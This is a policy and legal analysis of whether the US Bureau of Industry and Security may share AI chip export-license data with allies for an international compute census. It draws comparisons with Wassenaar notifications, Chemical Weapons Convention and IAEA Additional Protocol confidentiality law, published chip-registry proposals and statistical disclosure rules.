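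ECRA also gives the executive branch work that would be hard to do without sharing some information with other governments. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, the President must seek the cooperation of other governments and multilateral organizations in imposing consistent controls. The next section lets the Commerce Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the act, unless a law prohibits it. The policy statement in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* adds that the United States should coordinate its controls with the multilateral export control regimes, groups of states that agree on common lists of goods to control. These provisions are about rules rather than data, and American officials could persuade Japan to control the same chips without showing it any licenses. Still, it seems unlikely that Congress wanted close cooperation with allies while BIS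 told them nothing.

The President's role in foreign relations also supports sharing, because judges are reluctant to read a vague statute as a limit on what American officials may tell other governments in confidence. This argument is strong for a warning about a smuggler but much weaker for a regular transfer of every chip company's sales records.

### Reasons to think it may not

Section 1761(h)(3)(D) weakens the argument that BIS may share license data with allied governments. It allows BIS to give license information to agencies without enforcement authority, case by case. If the confidentiality rule restricted only publication, BIS would not have needed this permission. It would also be strange if BIS had to consider each Energy Department request individually but could send Japan everything at once.

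ECRA has no provision for sharing information with allied governments like the one Congress wrote for foreign investment reviews. ECRA became law on August 13, 2018, as part of a larger act. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), the same act contained the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, which changed how a committee led by the Treasury Secretary reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The investment review section of the U.S. Code prohibits making public what companies file with that committee, but it lets the Treasury Secretary authorize disclosure to the government of an ally or partner, as far as national security requires and under suitable confidentiality terms. Congress also urged the Secretary to set up a formal process for exchanging information with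 allies about particular technologies and the companies acquiring them.

Congress did this again in December 2025, in a law on American investment in sensitive technologies abroad. The U.S. Code's *Exemption from disclosure* lets the Secretary who administers that law share companies' filings with allied governments on almost identical terms. It also allows disclosures in the national security interest, including publishing anonymized data. These two powers are close to what a compute census would need, but they don't apply to export licenses. No statute or published agreement from 2025 or 2026 appears to open BIS's chip license files to allies.

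The comparison with the investment laws is good but not conclusive evidence. Both of those laws also have exceptions for court proceedings. Section 1761(h) has none, yet prosecutors can surely tell a jury whether a defendant had an export license, so the lack of an exception in section 1761(h) does not always mean that a disclosure is prohibited. Congress may also have mentioned allies in the investment laws mainly to set conditions on sharing with them.

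The Trade Secrets Act is a more serious obstacle because it also covers private disclosures and an official needs a law that authorizes the transfer. Silence in the law is not enough, even if it is under section 1761(h). The Commerce Secretary's general power to take necessary actions may not provide that authorization, since it excludes anything another law prohibits.

### The State Department's solution

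BIS does not appear to have published a legal opinion on either side. The State Department, which licenses weapons exports, has dealt with the problem in a regulation. The confidentiality clause in its statute, the Arms Export Control Act, borrows the wording of the Commerce Department's. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) shows that the clause used to refer to section 12(c) of the 1979 act. Congress replaced that reference in 2022 with one to several parts of ECRA, including section 1761(h), according to an amendment note in the U.S. Code. The two departments now work under the same confidentiality provision.

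The State Department's regulation is in the eCFR's *Disclosure of information*. In it, the Secretary of State has determined that two kinds of disclosure are in the national interest:

- giving information to foreign governments for law enforcement or regulatory purposes
- giving information to foreign governments and other US agencies as part of multilateral or bilateral export regimes.

The determination is permanent and covers whole classes of information, so officials do not need a new one for each file. It should also satisfy the Trade Secrets Act.

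The State Department may have made the determination out of caution rather than because it thinks the confidentiality rule restricts sharing with foreign governments. The same determination covers other US agencies, even though their officials are plainly not the public.

The EAR has no paragraph matching the State Department's, but the Commerce Secretary could probably add one. A smuggling tip would fit the State Department's wording on law enforcement. A census would fit the wording on export regimes if its members set it up as a regime, or the Secretary could write a separate determination for it. The choice between the two readings of section 1761(h) would then matter much less, because the Secretary can allow disclosure even under the stricter one.

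The arms law also bars the State Department from withholding the names of countries and the types and quantities of weapons licensed for them, unless officials determine that releasing this information would be contrary to the national interest. By default, the public can learn how many missiles the United States has licensed for a country, but it is legally unclear whether BIS may release the number of AI chips licensed for the same country, or any of its other totals. If Congress extended the arms rule to chips, BIS could contribute national totals to a census without any determination.

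### Tips about suspected smuggling

Governments share information most readily when they suspect someone of breaking the law. In June 2023 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand agreed to coordinate their enforcement of export controls, including by exchanging information. The United States, Japan and South Korea started a similar network for sensitive technologies in April 2024. Customs agencies can also use mutual assistance agreements to find out where a shipment went next.

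A tip can be short. Suppose BIS suspects that Straits Compute, the invented Malaysian buyer from the earlier example, is sending some of its servers to China through Yokohama. BIS could give Japanese customs the company's name, the model and perhaps the serial numbers, and leave out the price and the rest of the license. It already receives serial numbers for some powerful computers. Its *Special Reporting and Notification* rules require exporters who ship high-performance computers to certain countries to report the end user's name and address, the quantity, and the model and serial numbers by the end of the following month. Some AI servers may be powerful enough to fall under these rules.

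Tips alone would contribute little to a census, because they concern a small and unusual group of buyers and there is no public evidence that any of these networks shares complete license files. They could help correct a census afterwards if one country's license data placed servers in Malaysia but another country's customs officers had seen them leave.

### Wassenaar notifications

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main regular channel for telling other governments about licenses for dual-use goods. It began operating in 1996 as the successor to the Cold War export control group, and it has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Russia. Taiwan and China are not members. It is a political arrangement, not a treaty, and each government applies it at its own discretion.

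Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a list of dual-use goods to control. A shorter Sensitive List covers the goods that worry them more, and some of those are also on a Very Sensitive List. The Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) explains that what a government reports depends on which list the goods are on and whether it approved or denied the sale. The table shows what the United States would report about Larch's application to send 10,000 chips to Straits Compute if the chips were on one of the lists.

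| BIS's decision | Chips on the Sensitive List | Chips only on the general Dual-Use List |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | An individual notice within 60 days, with the number of chips, the buyer's name and address, the stated end use and the reason | A total twice a year, with the destination, the number of licenses and chips denied, and the reason |
| Approved | A total twice a year, with the number of chips and the destination | Nothing |

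Members share the names of buyers they have refused so that a company turned down in one country can't quietly buy the same goods in another. A government may approve a sale of sensitive goods that is essentially identical to one another member denied in the previous three years, but it must tell all the members within 60 days.

This system helps stop a buyer refused by one member from trying another, but it is badly suited to a census, which needs the names of companies that have chips. Members give names for denials but only country totals for approvals. The totals are hard to compare because governments may report either licenses issued or transfers made. One might report the 10,000 chips on Larch's license, and another the 8,000 that Larch shipped. Members report only exports to non-members, so sales to Germany, Japan or India would be missing. A government that wanted more could ask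 for details of a particular transfer through diplomatic channels.

The denial notices are probably the best evidence that the United States can lawfully send license data abroad. They contain a company's name, address and purpose, which section 1761(h) protects, and they go to dozens of governments, which treat them as privileged diplomatic communications. The US government either thinks this sharing is not public disclosure or relies on a national-interest determination. Either justification could also apply to a census, though the notices don't include prices and cover far fewer companies.

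Members of all four main export control regimes, not just Wassenaar, exchange information on license denials and sometimes on approvals, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

### Where AI chips fit

AI chips are largely outside this exchange. The United States created classifications 3A090 and 4A090 in 2022 without waiting for the other Wassenaar members. BIS copies the Wassenaar Sensitive List into the EAR as *Supplement No. 6 to Part 774*, and the August 2026 version in the Code of Federal Regulations includes neither classification. The list's only entry for complete computers is the narrow 4A001.a.2, and its electronics section consists mainly of specialized microwave parts. The United States therefore has no Wassenaar commitment to report that it approved H200s for Tencent, or to name a company that it refused.

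Some AI hardware is classified under other entries, and the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added special paragraphs to nine of them for products that meet the AI chip thresholds. According to the list in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, one of the nine is 4A003, which covers high-performance computers. That entry does come partly from Wassenaar, since BIS (2023) revised it to carry out decisions members made in 2021. The United States might therefore count refused sales of some AI servers in its twice-yearly denial totals. It would not have to report approved sales of the same servers, because 4A003 isn't on the Sensitive List.

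Adding AI chips to the Sensitive List would give members twice-yearly figures on chips approved for or sent to China, Malaysia and other non-members. But members decide by consensus, so Russia could block the change, and it would also receive the data if the change passed. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment among the updated entries but does not mention AI chips. The members are due to meet again in December 2026.

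American exporters would also have to report more if AI chips were added to the Sensitive List. BIS already knows what it has licensed, but companies can ship some goods under license exceptions, which are standing permissions for sales that meet set conditions. When companies use some of these exceptions to ship Sensitive List goods to non-members, BIS requires a report every six months that gives the classification, number of units and country, but not the buyer. Goods that need no license are exempt, so these reports would not have covered most of the chips that went to Malaysia before November 2026.

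### End-use checks

BIS needs a host government's cooperation to get information from an end-use check, and it has to share some information to get that cooperation. The U.S. Code lets BIS investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law", but an American statute cannot give an officer the right to enter a data center in Johor or Shanghai. Even asking Malaysia to help arrange a visit to Straits Compute would mean naming the company. This is further evidence that BIS does not treat every confidential disclosure to a foreign government as public.

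The US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce set formal terms for end-use visits in an exchange of letters in 2004. The ministry helps to arrange the visits, and its officials can attend. It also issues certificates about Chinese end users, and BIS requires exporters to give the certificate number in their reports on high-performance computers. The Chinese government may therefore already know the buyer, the stated purpose and what the officer saw. The text of the letters does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the United States promised to limit its use of the visits' results.

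BIS's main leverage is trade. In October 2022 it announced that if a foreign government prevented a check on a company for 60 days, BIS would begin putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes exporting to that company harder. After another 60 days without a check, it would begin moving the company to the Entity List. This policy can persuade a government to allow a check, but it doesn't determine who may see the officer's report.

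Governments regularly exchange information about denied licenses, but not about check results. If an officer found 7,900 of Straits Compute's 8,000 chips, BIS could tell Malaysian investigators about the missing 100 as an enforcement matter. Sending the count to a dozen census members would be more sensitive. Malaysia might feel it had agreed to a check on one company, not an international inventory of its data centers, and could be slower to allow the next visit. China would be even more likely to object, particularly if the results went to Japan or Taiwan.

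A government that wanted to use the checks for a census would therefore be wise to ask host countries for permission before the visits. It could ask to report only the number of chips found, without the address or the officer's comments. BIS would still have to decide that releasing the number was lawful, because a host government's consent does not remove the prohibition in section 1761(h).

### What allies could send back

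A census of chips would also need data from allies, whose officials have their own secrecy duties. The laws that impose these duties usually allow some official exchanges, but they rarely address a chip census directly.

European Union law is fairly open to sharing export license information. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports, member states tell one another about licenses they have denied, and talks with countries outside the EU can include exchanges of information. The European Commission also publishes yearly licensing data, with allowances for commercially sensitive details. But national governments issue the licenses, and the EU treaties let them withhold information if they consider disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. The United States would therefore probably need the agreement of each government whose files it wanted to see.

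The Netherlands matters mostly because of ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. Dutch license files could help estimate how many chips a factory abroad can produce, but they would not show where finished chips are. Dutch administrative law requires officials to keep confidential information secret unless another law requires disclosure or their duties make it necessary. The government could argue that exchanging data under a census agreement is one of those duties.

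Officials in Japan and South Korea face broader secrecy rules. Japan's National Public Service Act forbids them to reveal secrets they learned in their work, and South Korea's State Public Officials Act imposes a similar duty. Both laws mainly target unauthorized disclosures, so a transfer approved by the government would probably be lawful. A clear provision in a new law or agreement would still better protect the officials who send the files.

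Taiwan has the most valuable data because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there. Taiwan's Criminal Code punishes officials who reveal business secrets from their work without good reason, and a formal agreement would help show that they had a good reason. The United States and Taiwan have no diplomatic relations, so they normally make agreements through the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart. They could handle a census the same way, but Taiwan would have difficulty joining a census open only to recognized states.

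The US government can also avoid allied secrecy laws by asking companies directly. During the 2021 chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers around the world to voluntarily provide information about their inventories, orders and customers. TSMC replied but said it had not disclosed data on specific customers. ECRA also lets the Commerce Secretary require information from foreign companies when it is necessary to carry out the act. A foreign company might refuse, but it would risk losing access to American technology.

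BIS already uses this power for some AI chips. Since 2025, it has required quarterly reports from manufacturers that make 3A090 chips for certain designers. Each report gives the designer's name and address, the product, the model number if known, and the quantity sold to the designer that quarter. The manufacturer must also attach a form with the results of its checks on the customer. BIS can therefore learn directly from TSMC about production that may not appear in its export licenses.

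However, manufacturers do not have to report sales to authorized designers that are also on BIS's approved list, which includes Nvidia and AMD. The reporting requirement is meant to catch unknown companies that might be ordering chips for a company like Huawei, so it exempts the designers whose sales matter most for counting AI chips. BIS would have to remove that exemption before the reports could show how many AI chips TSMC makes, and it would still need other records to find out where the chips went.

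## Treaties that already send company data to an international body

BIS already collects confidential information from American companies for international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Additional Protocol between the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For each agreement, Congress passed a law that keeps the information from the public while the government sends it abroad. Neither law covers chips, but they are probably the best guide to what a law for a compute census would look like and how long it would take.

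### What chemical companies declare

The 193 member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention must report on their civilian chemical plants as well as on any weapons, because many chemicals that can go into weapons also have ordinary industrial uses. They send the reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, checks the reports and inspects some of the plants.

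How much a company reports depends on the chemical. Schedule 1 of the convention lists the most dangerous ones, such as nerve agents, while Schedules 2 and 3 list chemicals with wider commercial uses. BIS describes the American rules in its *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025). A plant that handled enough of a Schedule 2 chemical in any of the past three years must declare how much it produced, processed and consumed last year, and what it expects to do next year. For Schedule 3 chemicals, a plant declares only production above 30 metric tons. Makers of many other organic chemicals file a shorter declaration, or a one-page form if nothing has changed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Advance notification and annual report of all exports and imports*, the United States must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before any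 shipment of a Schedule 1 chemical, however small, to or from another member.

Companies send their forms to BIS, which checks them and compiles a report that the State Department forwards to the OPCW. Companies probably file 654 forms a year. BIS gives a total of 675 submissions, but its table suggests that this includes 21 inspections. Three full-time BIS employees process the forms. The paperwork takes companies about 3,700 hours a year, while the 21 inspections take about 12,100. Collecting declarations for a chip census might therefore take little work, with most of the burden coming from checking them.

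The government designed these forms for the treaty because it could not reuse existing data. Two government studies found that environmental reports omitted some relevant chemicals and covered manufacturers but not companies that processed or consumed the chemicals. Chip license files have similar gaps, since they cover only exports that need a license.

### How 22 U.S.C. 6744 protects the declarations

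The secrecy rule for chemical declarations is section 6744 of the U.S. Code's title on *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. It exempts companies' confidential business information from FOIA, with several exceptions. The first, which ECRA lacks, requires officials to give the information to the Technical Secretariat or to other member states as the convention provides. The Trade Secrets Act therefore does not stop an official from sending a company's declaration to The Hague, because doing so is a legal duty.

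Congressional committees can also get the information if their chairman or ranking minority member asks in writing, but they may not disclose it unless another law requires or allows it. This is stricter than ECRA, which lets the full committee decide to publish. A census law could give other countries' chip figures the stricter protection.

Another exception requires officials to share the information with other federal agencies that need it to enforce the law. They must also produce it in legal proceedings where it is relevant, keeping it confidential as far as practicable.

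Finally, the government must disclose any information whose release it finds to be in the national interest. An executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code gives this decision to the State Department, in coordination with an interagency group. Before such a release of confidential business information, the government must normally give the company 30 days' notice. If the company objects, the government must hold a hearing and tell the company the outcome at least 10 days before the release. The government can skip the notice for national security or law enforcement reasons. Exporters have none of these rights when the Commerce Secretary decides to publish their chip licenses.

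An official who willfully leaks protected information faces up to five years in prison. The section also applies to the Technical Secretariat's employees, but a prosecutor would probably need the OPCW's director-general to waive an employee's immunity first.

### Secrecy at the OPCW

The convention's confidentiality annex entitles members to the declarations they need to judge whether others are complying, and members can ask for lists of declared plants. Russia and China are members, so both can see much of what American chemical companies declare. The Secretariat classifies documents by sensitivity and gives access only to staff with security clearances. A member can also ask for extra protection. One of the eight states that declared chemical weapons has kept its name secret, and the annual report by the OPCW (2025) calls it only "a State Party". Outside experts have long identified it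 as South Korea.

The OPCW has had several security failures, although none of the known ones exposed an American company's declaration. In May 2019 an internal engineering assessment of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared on a website. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that two former officials had broken their secrecy obligations.

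Member governments have also caused problems. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, a blog article about Douma, recounts how Russian agents tried to hack into the OPCW's wifi. Russia also obtained a Swiss laboratory's confidential report on the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal, and its foreign minister quoted from the report at a news conference. More often, member states mishandle confidential information by mistake. In 2024 the OPCW recorded 10 incidents of mishandling by member states, down from 25 in 2023, and a high volume of phishing and malware attacks on its staff.

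### Nuclear exports and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under an additional protocol, a country tells the agency about more of its nuclear industry, including research, uranium mines and factories that make specialized equipment. The United States, which already has nuclear weapons, had no obligation to accept an additional protocol but did so mainly to encourage other countries to follow.

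Nuclear export reports to the IAEA are the closest existing match for a chip census. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement 0694-0135* (2023), the United States must tell the IAEA every quarter about each export of listed nuclear equipment and certain materials. The report lists the item, the quantity, the date and the recipient's intended place of use. Companies have 15 days after the end of the quarter to file. The IAEA can also ask the importing country to confirm what arrived, which would be a useful check on chips too.

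The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted no export forms for 2022, so there is little evidence of how the export reporting system would handle a large volume of trade. In the same year, 63 locations and 11 larger nuclear sites filed other reports. BIS compiles the national declaration, but licensees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report under that agency's rules, according to BIS's *U.S. Additional Protocol* page. BIS's rules also exempt locations of the Energy, Defense and State Departments and the CIA.

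The secrecy rule is a single sentence in the U.S. Code's *Protection of confidentiality of information* (2021). It exempts all information the government acquires under the protocol from FOIA. The rule has no national-interest exception and is broader than the chemical rule, which covers only confidential business information. It does not mention sharing with the IAEA, because the protocol itself requires that sharing.

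Other governments generally see the IAEA's conclusions about the United States but not its declaration. Rivals might accept this more readily than the Chemical Weapons Convention's model, in which members can examine one another's declarations. But they would have to trust the agency's staff to count correctly, since they could not check the figures themselves.

### The national security exclusion

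The protocol lets the United States withhold locations and information of direct national security significance, and Congress has required it to do so. The Additional Protocol chapter of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title forbids officials to declare such sites if they belong, or once belonged, to the Defense or Energy Departments. Nothing in the law allows officials to give the IAEA classified information. The President must send Congress a list of the places the government plans to declare 60 days before the IAEA receives it, and must give the same notice before adding or removing any. The law also requires assessments, at least every five years, of whether inspections could expose secrets.

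Congress would almost certainly want a similar exclusion in a compute census, because American military and intelligence agencies use AI chips. The exclusion would do more damage to a census than it does to additional protocols. Additional protocols are mainly meant to find secret nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons, so gaps in the American declaration matter little. But if a census was meant to compare American and Chinese computing power, both governments could leave out the data centers that worried the other side most. They would also have to decide how to treat commercial data centers that do some classified work.

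### The leak of the first nuclear declaration

The first American declaration became public before the IAEA had received it. On May 7, 2009, the Government Printing Office put the 266-page draft on its website. It listed civilian nuclear sites and activities, and gave the building and vault numbers for highly enriched uranium stored at a plant in Tennessee.

GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009) describes how the mistake happened. The IAEA's software had marked the pages "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", but that label has no legal force in the United States. American agencies used their own labels for sensitive material and did not put them on every page of the combined draft. The law required the President to send the draft to Congress, where the House Parliamentarian noticed that it was unclassified and thought it could be published. A clerk was unsure, so she locked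 it in a safe and asked several offices for advice. She ordered the printing after an IAEA official in New York told her, correctly, that each member state could decide how to treat its own declaration.

The printers made more than 900 copies. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that campaigns against excessive government secrecy, found the document online and posted it too. Officials told GAO that the release did not appear to have harmed national security because most of the facts were already public, but that combining them in one document had made them sensitive. The Federation's *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage* called it surprising that auditors wanted stricter secrecy after a harmless leak. A list of large AI data centers would raise the same dispute, because companies announce many of them. A census law should settle which American secrecy label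 applies before anyone sends a draft list to Congress.

### How long the two agreements took

The United States issued rules for companies' declarations about seven years after signing the Chemical Weapons Convention. It made its first declaration under the Additional Protocol to its nuclear safeguards agreement 11 years after signing the protocol.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Additional Protocol |
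|---|---|---|
| United States signs | January 1993 | June 1998 |
| President sends it to the Senate | November 1993 | May 2002 |
| Senate consents | April 1997 | March 2004 |
| Congress passes the implementing law | October 1998 | December 2006 |
| BIS publishes rules for companies | December 1999 | October 2008 |
| Declarations begin under those rules | 2000 | July 2009 |

Much of the delay was political. The Senate held the chemical convention for more than three years, and nearly four years passed before a president sent it the nuclear protocol. Even after ratifying the chemical convention, which took effect in April 1997, the United States went more than two and a half years without rules for collecting its companies' declarations. By comparison, BIS has rewritten its AI chip rules several times since October 2022.

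### Legal routes for a compute census

A compute census would not have to follow the same path as these treaties. It has at least five possible routes, and the faster ones are generally easier to reverse.

| Route | What it needs | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with an implementing law | Consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, then a law passed by both houses | The President withdraws, or Congress changes the law |
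| Agreement approved by Congress | A law passed by both houses | The President withdraws, or Congress changes the law |
| Executive agreement | The President's approval and a national-interest determination by the Commerce Secretary | A later President or Secretary reverses the decision |
| License condition | A BIS decision, and exporters who accept the condition | BIS drops the condition, or exporters stop applying |
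| Direct reporting by companies | Companies' agreement, or a law or regulation that requires it | Companies stop reporting, or officials repeal the requirement |

A treaty with an implementing law could settle nearly every problem. Congress could require data centers inside the United States to report and could copy section 6744's duty to share information. It could also state whether national totals are public and limit what committees may publish. The treaty would still not be permanent. President Trump withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 without the Senate's approval, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop President Carter from ending a defense treaty with Taiwan. The implementing law would remain law after a withdrawal, but a duty to share data "in accordance with" the treaty would presumably lapse.

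An agreement approved by Congress could contain the same rules as a treaty without needing two-thirds of the Senate. Congress approved the current trade agreement with Mexico and Canada this way. In practice, most legislation needs 60 Senate votes to end debate, which is only a few votes short of two-thirds, but one law could both approve the agreement and put it into effect.

An executive agreement is the fastest of the routes that would use license files. The Commerce Secretary could issue a standing determination for the census body, similar to the State Department's determination for weapons licenses, and a separate one for shipment filings.

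The executive branch already makes chip deals without new laws. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), these include technology partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and trade agreements whose foreign parties must align with American export controls and coordinate on enforcement. BIS does not say that any of them involves sharing license files. But under this route, the next Secretary could withdraw the determination as easily as the last one made it. It also would not stop congressional committees from demanding and publishing other countries' data.

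BIS could add **a license condition** requiring exporters to agree to tell the census body where their chips went and to get buyers to report any later move. Exporters should send the reports themselves, because their consent would not allow BIS to disclose the data. BIS already attaches demanding terms to chip exports to China, so this would not be a big change. But the condition would cover only chips that need a license and are exported after BIS introduces it. Foreign governments might also object to a US license that required companies on their territory to report to an international body.

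**Direct reporting** would avoid license files. Chip makers could report what they sold and data centers what they installed, which would cover chips in the United States and in countries where no license is required. This is the option closest to the chemical model, in which companies fill in forms designed for the treaty. If reporting were voluntary, Nvidia could start quickly after checking its customer contracts, but its refusal would leave an enormous gap. Competitors would also need to avoid violating antitrust law if they could see one another's recent sales. If BIS instead required companies to report under ECRA, section 1761(h) would protect the reports, and BIS might again need a determination to share them. A new law could avoid this problem by requiring companies to send the reports straight to the census body.

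Whichever route the government chose, ending American participation would stop new data sharing, but other members would still know what they had already seen. An executive agreement might therefore begin with national totals and withhold buyers' names until Congress passed a law.

### Where chips differ from chemicals and nuclear equipment

The chemical industry is spread much more widely than the chip industry. According to the OPCW, members had declared 5,502 industrial facilities in 80 countries at the end of 2024. A national total for a common chemical can therefore combine many companies' figures. Nvidia designs and TSMC makes such a large share of advanced AI chips that a total could reveal a lot about either company. But a census body could learn most of what it needed about production from a few companies.

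Chips also move more than chemical plants do. About a fifth of the forms that American chemical companies file are one-page forms for plants where nothing has changed. Members have until March 31 to declare the previous year's activities, so a change in January can take almost 15 months to show up. Only 76 of the 102 states that filed declarations in 2024 met the deadline, and the OPCW (2026) counted 72 states that met the March 2026 deadline. Members traditionally send classified declarations by diplomatic pouch, which can cause further delays, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). The secure electronic alternative had registered users from 66 states by the end of 2024. A chip census with the same timetable would be badly out of date for any country where companies were building data centers quickly.

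Two countries' figures for the same transfer often don't match. In members' declarations for 2023, the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 (70%) of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that were large enough to declare. For Schedule 1 chemicals, sender and recipient both declared 28 of 29 transfers. Governments must announce each Schedule 1 transfer in advance, but these transfers are also rare, so the comparison does not prove that advance notice would work for chips. Two governments would find it easier to agree on a number of chips than on the weight of a diluted chemical, because chips come in whole units and many servers have serial numbers.

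The hardest difference between these treaties and a compute census is that the United States and China would be revealing the size and location of computing capacity both are racing to build. A rival could use the data to plan sabotage, or to find out which smuggled chips American officials had missed. By contrast, every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has renounced chemical weapons, and the United States keeps its nuclear weapons sites out of its declarations to the IAEA.

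A rival might also submit a false declaration. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW was still trying to resolve gaps in Syria's declarations more than a decade later. If China hid some of its data centers for that long, the United States would have traded accurate information for misleading information.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members a commercial reason to cooperate. BIS warns that if the United States failed to report, it could face trade restrictions that would effectively shut American companies out of the international chemical trade. A census could offer a similar incentive by making it easier for members to buy advanced chips, but that would give China little reason to join unless the United States also relaxed its export controls.

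## Census designs that reveal less

A government could take part in a compute census without sending anyone its license files. It could share only totals, publish a code that locks in its records without revealing them, or calculate a combined total with other governments without revealing its own figures. Each method would reduce some of the legal obstacles to sharing BIS's data, but none can detect a false figure. Most published proposals for AI agreements would require a register of chips and their owners, which would reveal more.

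### What published proposals would have states declare

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a directory that links each AI chip's unique identifier to its owner, so that inspectors could choose chips to examine. If a chip went missing on the way from the factory, the last company to hold it would be responsible. Under the treaty that Baker (2023) describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, states would also report the chips' locations and technical specifications to an international organization.

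Registers have since become a standard part of such plans. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a register of chip locations.

The details vary widely in work from 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty led by the United States and China. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cover how states could check one another's compliance with many kinds of AI rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) catalogs the available methods, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*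 (2025) focuses on chip production.

| Proposal | What the declaration would contain | Threshold | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | An international technical body, which passes everything to the United States and China |
| Harack and colleagues | Each chip's identifier and owner, and possibly its location | Left open | Left open |
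| Baker and colleagues | Who owns large clusters and how they use them | Thousands of chips | Whoever checks compliance, in confidence |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chips owned and their locations, updated after every sale | For data centers, about 1 megawatt, or 1,000 H100s | A central regulator |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Production volumes, specifications and sales records | High-performance chips, still to be defined | An international body |

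An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the draft treaty would cover quite small companies. BIS measures computing power by total processing performance, which is 253,184 for 16 H100s. The threshold in its November 2026 rule on remote access is 12 million, about 47 times as high.

The draft treaty would also require much more recent data than BIS has. States would submit their registers within 120 days, update them at least every 90 days and announce any planned transfer of chips 14 days ahead. License records don't show how the chips are connected to one another.

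Scher and colleagues would have the technical body protect commercial and state secrets, but it could not withhold anything from the US or Chinese government. If Japan's register listed a company's chips, China would see the entry. Baker and colleagues consider ownership data less sensitive than data on how companies use their chips, which could include the AI models themselves. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That is a reasonable answer to fears of military targeting, but it does little to reassure an exporter that wants to hide its customer list from a competitor.

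For military chips, Harack and colleagues suggest recording a less precise location, or having a state take responsibility for a chip without saying exactly where it is.

Some of the proposals would use trade records to check the register. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors, and international inspectors could check samples instead of reading everything. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, deal most directly with BIS's own files. They suggest that inspectors could compare the chips in a data center with license applications and export filings, but warn that these records show cumulative shipments, not current stock. BIS already requires data centers it has approved in advance, called Data Center Validated End Users, to provide inventory logs and reports twice a year, and it could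 extend that duty to others.

None of these proposals appears to explain how BIS could lawfully send its files abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave legal and commercial obstacles out of their analysis.

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how much is already public. It traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them, but it identified the facilities that house only 15%. A census that listed only the largest owners would therefore reveal less new information than one that listed locations, but it would also be less useful.

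### Publishing only totals

Statistical agencies have long had to publish figures on industries with only a few companies. Many of them use the p-percent rule, under which an agency withholds a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p percent. In symbols, the agency withholds the total T if

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

where x₁ is the largest contribution and x₂ the second largest. The left side is what all the smaller contributors add up to, and it is the only thing that blurs the second-largest company's estimate. The agency chooses p and often keeps it secret.

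The China licenses that the House Foreign Affairs Committee made public covered 879,868 chips, almost 580,000 from Nvidia and about 300,000 from AMD. If BIS had published only the total, AMD could have subtracted its own figure to get Nvidia's exactly, and Nvidia could have done the same to get AMD's. With only two suppliers, the left side of the formula is always zero, so the total fails the rule for any p above zero, however many chips it covers.

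A third supplier would help only if it were large enough. If p is 10, the smaller suppliers would together need approval for at least 58,000 chips, a tenth of Nvidia's number. AMD's estimate of Nvidia's figure would then be at least 10% too high. But AMD and the third supplier could still work out Nvidia's number by combining their own figures.

BIS could also round the total, but it would have to round very coarsely to hide Nvidia's figure. If BIS rounded to the nearest 100,000, the total would be 900,000 and AMD would estimate Nvidia's figure at 600,000, only about 3% too high. If BIS rounded to the nearest 500,000, the total would be 1 million and AMD's estimate would be about 21% too high. But anyone using the census would then know only that BIS had approved between 750,000 and 1.25 million chips.

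The same total protects the buyers much better. Tencent and ByteDance are apparently the largest buyers, with 150,000 chips each. The other buyers account for almost 580,000, nearly four times Tencent's figure, so the total easily passes when p is 10. BIS would therefore have to test each total separately for sellers and buyers.

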